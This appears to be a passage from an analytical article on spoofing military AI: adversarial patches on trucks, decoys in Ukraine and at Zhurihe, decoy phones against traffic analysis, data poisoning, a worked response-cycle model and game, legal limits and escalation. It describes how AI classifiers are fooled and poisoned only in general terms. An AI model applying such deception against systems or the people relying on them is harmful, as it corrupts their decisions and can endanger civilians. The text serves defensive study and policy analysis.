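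where v is its speed towards or away from the radar and λ is the wavelength. A bomber approaching at 100 metres a second changes the frequency by about 377 hertz. Strips drifting towards the radar on a wind of 10 metres a second change it by only about 38 hertz. A receiver that filters out small changes can therefore remove the strips and keep the bomber. It would also remove a bomber flying across the beam, because its speed towards the radar is close to zero.

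Window still caused severe disruption in the raid on Hamburg, more than six months after the test station's report. Germany knew of the attack and had an idea for a defence, but this did not protect the radars in service. Germany also had to change how it responded to bombing raids, as Spartacus Educational notes.

### Where the comparison with AI holds

Window, the foil strips that British bombers dropped to confuse German radar, resembles the spoofing of AI. It exploited the way a receiver tells a target from its background, and it cost little compared with the system it disrupted. The Germans responded by also measuring the target's speed, much as a drone's owner might add a thermal camera. Both air forces also understood that using the strips would reveal the idea to the enemy.

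An engineer could work out the length of Window's strips from the radar's wavelength, but an attacker who wants to fool a trained model has to search for a pattern, and retraining may make that pattern useless. Window also misled the radar operators, while a person can usually still recognise a truck that carries a patch.

Fear of imitation probably also matters less for patches. The same kind of strip could work against both British and German radars if cut to the right length, whereas a patch calculated for one drone's model may work poorly against the enemy's. The enemy could still easily copy the idea of using patches.

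Finally, operators could see at once that something had gone wrong when their screens filled with echoes, whereas a successful hiding attack produces an ordinary picture of an empty road. An opinion article in Defense News compares Window with polluting the data behind Chinese language models, for example by giving American weapons misleading names. That differs even more from Window, since the owner might not notice polluted data for months.

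### RAND's response cycle

Zhang and colleagues took from the electronic warfare of the Second World War the lesson that a side does better if it is quick to recognise that the enemy has defeated its equipment, withdraw that equipment and issue a replacement. They applied this to AI using a simplified version of the "observe, orient, decide, act" loop devised by the American military thinker John Boyd.

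| Stage | What the defender does | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Observe and orient | Notices that something is fooling the AI | Highly variable |
| Decide | Develops a software fix, another countermeasure or a new procedure | Days to weeks |
| Act | Installs the change and trains people | Hours for software, weeks for people |

These are the researchers' estimates, not measurements from real attacks on military AI. How long it takes to notice an attack depends on luck, how often people make spot checks, and whether statistics reveal a change.

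An invented example shows why using a spoof can reveal it. Suppose 20 patterned trucks pass the drones each day, each appearing in one picture, and the software misses them all. People check 1% of the pictures in which the software found nothing, and they recognise a truck in 90% of the checked pictures that contain one. Each trip then has a 0.9% chance of exposing the pattern. If the trips are independent, discovery takes 5.6 days on average, and the chance that the pattern is still secret falls to 50% after 77 trips. With 100 patterned trucks a day, discovery takes 1.1 days on average.

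The crew's commander therefore has a reason to save a good pattern for an important convoy. Even without a spot check, the other side may discover the deception when a drone pilot sees a truck that the software missed, or when supplies reach the front by a road that appeared empty. A missile strike can also reveal that a decoy was only fabric and air.

Noticing takes time on both sides. Let C be the number of days the drone's owner needs to notice a pattern and answer it. The truck's owner then needs L days to notice that the pattern has stopped working and P days to repaint. If this cycle repeats, the pattern works for a share of the time equal to

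C / (C + L + P).

Suppose the drone's owner takes 10 days to notice and 4 to install a fix, while L and P are 7 days each. The pattern then works 50% of the time. Installing the fix in 1 day instead of 4 would reduce this to 44%, while noticing in 1 day instead of 10 would reduce it to 26%.

If the response also requires three weeks of training, C rises to 35 days and the pattern works 71% of the time. Noticing the pattern nine days earlier reduces that share only to 65%. A countermeasure that needs no new training would help more.

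Zhang and colleagues recommend support teams that watch for patterns in the AI's failures. They doubt that an enemy would keep repainting a patch the size of a football field if the defender could detect it within a few days. A smaller pattern on a truck is easier to replace, so it might still be worthwhile even if the defender detects it quickly.

### A game with invented payoffs

In the response cycle, one side moves and the other reacts, but often both have to choose without knowing what the other will do. Suppose each truck can be plain or patterned, and each drone can carry ordinary software or software that also detects patterns. The pattern-detecting software is good at finding patterned trucks but misses more plain ones than the ordinary software does. The table gives the percentage of trucks that escape, using invented figures.

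| | Ordinary software | Pattern-hunting software |
|---|---|---|
| Plain truck | 20% | 40% |
| Patterned truck | 70% | 10% |

If the drones carry ordinary software, the trucks are better off with patterns. The drones are then better off with software that looks for patterns, which makes plain trucks the better choice. Once the trucks are plain, ordinary software is better for the drones again. No fixed pair of choices is stable, because one side can always gain by changing.

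A mixed strategy avoids this by making each choice at random with a chosen probability. Let q be the share of drones with pattern-hunting software. The escape rates are

- 20(1 − q) + 40q = 20 + 20q for a plain truck
- 70(1 − q) + 10q = 70 − 60q for a patterned truck.

The drones' owner sets these equal, so that the enemy gains nothing by favouring either kind of truck. This gives 80q = 50, or q = 62.5%. The trucks' owner chooses the share of patterned trucks, p, in the same way. The escape rate is 20 + 50p against ordinary software and 40 − 30p against the hunting software, and setting these equal gives p = 25%. With these shares, 32.5% of trucks escape, and neither side can do better by changing only its own mix.

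If the owner put pattern-hunting software on every drone, 40% of trucks would escape, because the enemy would send only plain ones. Mixing the software across the drones therefore lowers the share that escapes by 7.5 percentage points, provided the enemy can't tell which software a drone carries.

With the game's payoffs, reducing a countermeasure's side effects lowers the overall escape rate more than making it better at catching spoofs. If better hunting software let no patterned trucks escape, instead of 10%, the overall rate would fall only from 32.5% to 31.1%. If it instead let 30% of plain trucks escape, rather than 40%, the overall rate would fall to 27.1%, because most trucks are plain when both sides play well.

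Real commanders don't know the payoffs exactly, can invent options that aren't in the table, and may be slow to change software or paint. The game still explains why a spoof can stay rare even when it works well against an unprepared drone.

### Chinese writing and the Zhurihe exercise

In May 2025, the Chinese military newspaper PLA Daily argued that the surest way to "break intelligence" was to attack the data, algorithms and computing power of an opponent's AI together, according to Defense One. Attacks on data include using coatings and emitters to make one vehicle resemble another to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and even to imitate the other vehicle's engine vibration. Attacks on algorithms use crafted inputs to make the software search fruitlessly. Attacks on computing power range from strikes on data centres to floods of electromagnetic noise.

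Some training follows these ideas. In August 2023, a Chinese air force drone regiment added real and false targets to its exercises, so that crews had to tell them apart. Chinese companies also advertise camouflage against several types of sensor, signature simulators and inflatable decoys. Articles and catalogues show what the army wants and could buy, but not how well any of it works against foreign software.

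The PLA's night exercise with decoy guns, at Zhurihe in the Gobi Desert, is the most detailed example. The Blue Force fired at the decoys, which appeared to go up in smoke. When Blue began moving to avoid return fire, the controllers stopped the exercise and announced that Blue had already lost more than half of its fire units.

The decoys wasted Blue's ammunition and also made Blue reveal its positions. A defender who compares only the price of a shell with that of a decoy would miss the second effect. But the account gives no number of decoys or shots. It also doesn't separate the errors of Blue's AI from those of its soldiers, so the same trap might have worked on a force without AI.

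### Decoys in Ukraine

Russia has used aerial decoys on a large scale since 2024. War on the Rocks describes unarmed Gerbera and Parodiya drones fitted with a Luneburg lens, a device that reflects radar waves back towards their source. The lens can make a light foam or wooden drone's radar echo similar enough to an armed drone's for a defender to treat it as a threat. The article cites media reports that decoys made up half of the drones in some attacks.

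Each decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western surface-to-air interceptor costs from several hundred thousand to several million dollars. If an attack includes 50 decoys and the defender fires one $500,000 interceptor at each, the defender spends $25 million to stop decoys worth less than $500,000. With Ukraine's $2,500 Sting interceptor drones, the same defence would cost $125,000, which is less than the cost of the decoys if each is priced near $10,000. In this case, a cheaper weapon may be a better countermeasure than software that recognises the decoys.

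Decoys are harder to justify on cost on the ground, where a good inflatable armoured vehicle costs $10,000 to $100,000 and a small attack drone can cost about $400 before its sensor and explosive are added. The decoy can still pay for itself if it saves a real tank or draws attention away from an advance. The author would like to see radio and heat emitters that cost a fraction of $400, but finds no documented use of them.

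He sells decoys, and he says their effect on automated classifiers is a hypothesis. He expects a new false signature to work only briefly, because the enemy will retrain its software on confirmed examples. He also hypothesises that a decoy the software rejects might use up some of its capacity.

In September 2026, a Ukrainian operation called Vivaldi combined decoys with other measures. The Third Army Corps struck Russian electronic warfare equipment and drone pilots, enforced silence about its plans and jammed drones. It then used feints and false signatures before retaking the settlement of Nove. The corps commander called deception a key factor in the success, but this is the unit's own judgement, and it doesn't show how much the deception contributed or whether it fooled any AI.

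### Decoy phones

The Pentagon is looking for a device that can deceive software that analyses mobile phone activity. Even without listening to a call, an enemy can learn a lot from a phone's location, identity and times of use. A cluster of phones at an unmarked building may reveal a headquarters, and a sudden silence may mean that a mission is about to begin. Studying such patterns is called traffic analysis.

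In September 2026 the Pentagon invited small companies to propose decoys that generate the signals of invented people, according to Military Times. Each device should weigh less than two pounds (0.9 kilograms), run for up to 36 hours and imitate at least two of these "personas", rising eventually to four or more. It must at least defeat basic traffic analysis, and later it should also defeat behavioural tracking by advanced AI.

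A simple program that counts phones might count any decoy that stays switched on. A program that has learned daily routines might detect that a phone never moves at lunchtime, or that two phones supposedly carried by strangers always move together. To fool that program, a decoy needs a believable routine, which is harder to maintain for weeks than for the 36 hours a battery charge lasts.

The Pentagon has planned for the enemy's response to devices it has not yet bought. Its request remains open until 21 October 2026, so there is no performance to report. The underlying method dates back to at least 1941, when Japan used false radio traffic to persuade American analysts that its fleet was in home waters while it sailed towards Pearl Harbor.

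### Does the contest ever settle?

The examples suggest a general argument:

1. Every defence leaves some inputs that can still fool the system.
2. The enemy can find one of them.
3. The enemy can use it in the field at a cost worth paying.
4. The defender can find and field an answer at a cost worth paying.
5. Therefore every defence leads to a new attack, every attack leads to a new defence, and the contest never settles.

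Premise 1 is well supported. Certified methods cover only changes within a stated limit, and a good enough decoy can fool a careful person too.

Whether an enemy finds a system's weaknesses depends on what it can learn about the system. The European Leadership Network's *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems* notes that a cyber attack often takes less expertise and fewer resources than designing and training the system it targets. An enemy who steals the model can test patterns against it repeatedly. An enemy who only sees which trucks survive has far less information, and may not discover some weaknesses.

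Premise 3 is the weakest, because an attack can remain possible long after it has stopped being worthwhile. A pattern that fools a distant camera may have to be too large to fit on a truck. A decoy that imitates a truck's shape, heat, radar echo, radio traffic and daily movements may cost nearly as much as a truck. The enemy could build such a decoy, but would often do better to buy another truck or travel in bad weather.

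Defences that cover whole classes of attack also weaken premise 3. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) calls strong cyber defence the first line of defence against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks. Attackers who are kept out of a network can't alter its images, whatever pattern they have calculated. Radar likewise doesn't detect colour, so no choice of paint colour can fool it. Such defences can still fail, and the National Academies recommend several layers because tests can't cover every possible breach. But a slightly different pattern won't get past these defences, so the enemy has to find a different route.

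The defender faces practical limits too, so premise 4 isn't certain either. The European Leadership Network warns that making AI more resilient often reduces its performance, and that fixing one weakness can make others worse. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a report for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, points out that shielding and hardening add cost and weight and reduce endurance. This is a particular problem for cheap drones. The exchange could therefore end with the attacker ahead.

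In the conclusion, "settle" can also mean either that the two sides' strategies stop changing or that spoofing stops. In the game above, individual trucks keep changing between plain and patterned, but the shares stay at 75% and 25%. Spoofing continues, but neither side has a reason to change its strategy. If the pattern-hunting software had no side effects and let only 20% of plain trucks escape, every drone should carry it and every truck should be plain. Spoofing would then stop, at least until someone invented a new option.

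The argument supports the narrower claim that no known defence stops every form of spoofing. It doesn't show that each new defence will provoke an attack worth making, or that the two sides will keep countering each other indefinitely.

### Is the weakness new?

Kunertova argues that the vulnerabilities AI creates for armed forces are not fundamentally different from existing cyber risks. The consequences are different, because once commanders depend on AI, interference can affect what they see and decide. Her report draws on interviews, a workshop and scenarios, not on attacks against working systems.

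The participants thought the most likely attacks on military AI would be blinding sensors, spreading misinformation to confuse algorithms, damaging undersea cables and spying on suppliers' laboratories. None of these requires a calculated patch. They also considered people more vulnerable than data, algorithms or computing power, because people fall for personalised scams and lose skills when they delegate tasks to machines.

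In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (2024), Jonathan Kwik, a scholar of the law of war, calls adversarial inputs and poisoning "uniquely AI" because they exploit a model's dependence on training data. An attacker can use an adversarial input without access to the system, just by changing what its sensors record.

Both views can be right about different things. The aim of the attack and many of its routes are old, but a bumper sticker that makes a tank look like a tractor only to software exploits a new mechanism. The similarity to older attacks matters more to a commander planning how to cope with a loss of reliable information, while the mechanism matters more to the engineer repairing the system, since closing a network port won't change what a model has learned.

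### Legal limits when civilians may be hit

The law of war allows ruses, such as camouflage and decoys, but prohibits perfidy. Perfidy means killing, injuring or capturing enemies by making them falsely believe that the law protects someone or something. Misusing a red cross to protect an ammunition truck is unlawful even when it isn't perfidy. Kwik regards most countermeasures against AI as lawful ruses. Even when an enemy uses them, the owner of a weapon must still distinguish soldiers from civilians and take precautions.

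The difficult cases arise when a spoof changes whom the weapon hits. A hacker who takes over a drone and directs it at a target is carrying out an attack and has an attacker's duties. A person who displays a pattern to fool the drone doesn't steer it, but may still cause it to fire at someone else. Kwik gives the example of a force that makes an autonomous weapon mistake handbags for rifles near a busy market, to draw fire away from its own soldiers.

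He proposes a test based on foreseeable harm. If the spoofer can foresee that the spoof will cause harm of this kind, it may count as an attack, and the main responsibility for precautions may pass from the weapon's owner to the spoofer. Otherwise, that responsibility stays with the owner.

On this test, stripes that make a drone fly past an empty stretch of road would normally remain a ruse. An inflatable missile launcher beside an occupied block of flats would be much harder to justify, since it is meant to attract a strike. A calculated pattern falls between the two when its designer can't predict what the model will output instead of "truck", and so might foresee an error but not who would be hurt.

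Kwik's test is a proposal, not an established rule. He developed it partly because the present uncertainty could let each side call the other the attacker and deny responsibility. A spoof's effects may spread beyond its intended target. Homeland Security Newswire warns that poisoning data only to fool a targeting system may cause economic losses, harm to civilians and escalation.

### Escalation

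*Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a RAND Europe study for the British foreign ministry, examines how attacks on military AI could affect strategic stability. RAND's *Future C2 and Counter-C2 systems* (2026) defines strategic stability as a condition in which no state believes it can gain a decisive advantage through force, including by striking first or escalating a conflict.

The researchers analysed five scenarios. RAND's *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems* lists their findings:

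- If allies and enemies believe that Britain's AI is vulnerable, its defence becomes less credible.
- Attacks on AI may favour the side on the offensive.
- It can be hard to tell an attack from an ordinary malfunction, or to identify the attacker, which can lead to mistrust and miscalculation.
- The spread of the technology to groups other than states makes it even harder to identify an attacker.
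- Conventional and nuclear forces may share command and communications systems, so an attack on one could accidentally affect the other.

Scenarios can show how a crisis might develop, but not how likely it is. The first finding doesn't depend on whether the AI is actually vulnerable. A government that exaggerates its enemy's ability to spoof could lose confidence in a system that works, and hiding its own system's weaknesses could lead allies to rely on a flawed one.

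Kunertova argues that offensive use of AI doesn't by itself raise or lower the threshold for using nuclear weapons, because states respond mainly to the target, the damage and the casualties. When workshop participants considered a drone attack in the Baltic region, they preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare to physical strikes. They regarded a nuclear explosion designed to disable electronics as highly escalatory and politically unacceptable.

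This is compatible with RAND Europe's warning. A spoofed weapon may hit the wrong target, and the other side will respond to the casualties before anyone knows whether software, an enemy or a tired operator caused the error. Kunertova also expects complex AI systems to have accidents that are hard to distinguish from foreign interference.

RAND Europe recommends fallback systems, reviews after serious incidents, agreed red lines and communication channels with adversaries. A channel would let one government tell another that a strike was a mistake. The other government would still have to decide whether to believe it, and the evidence might be classified software that neither side would want to show.
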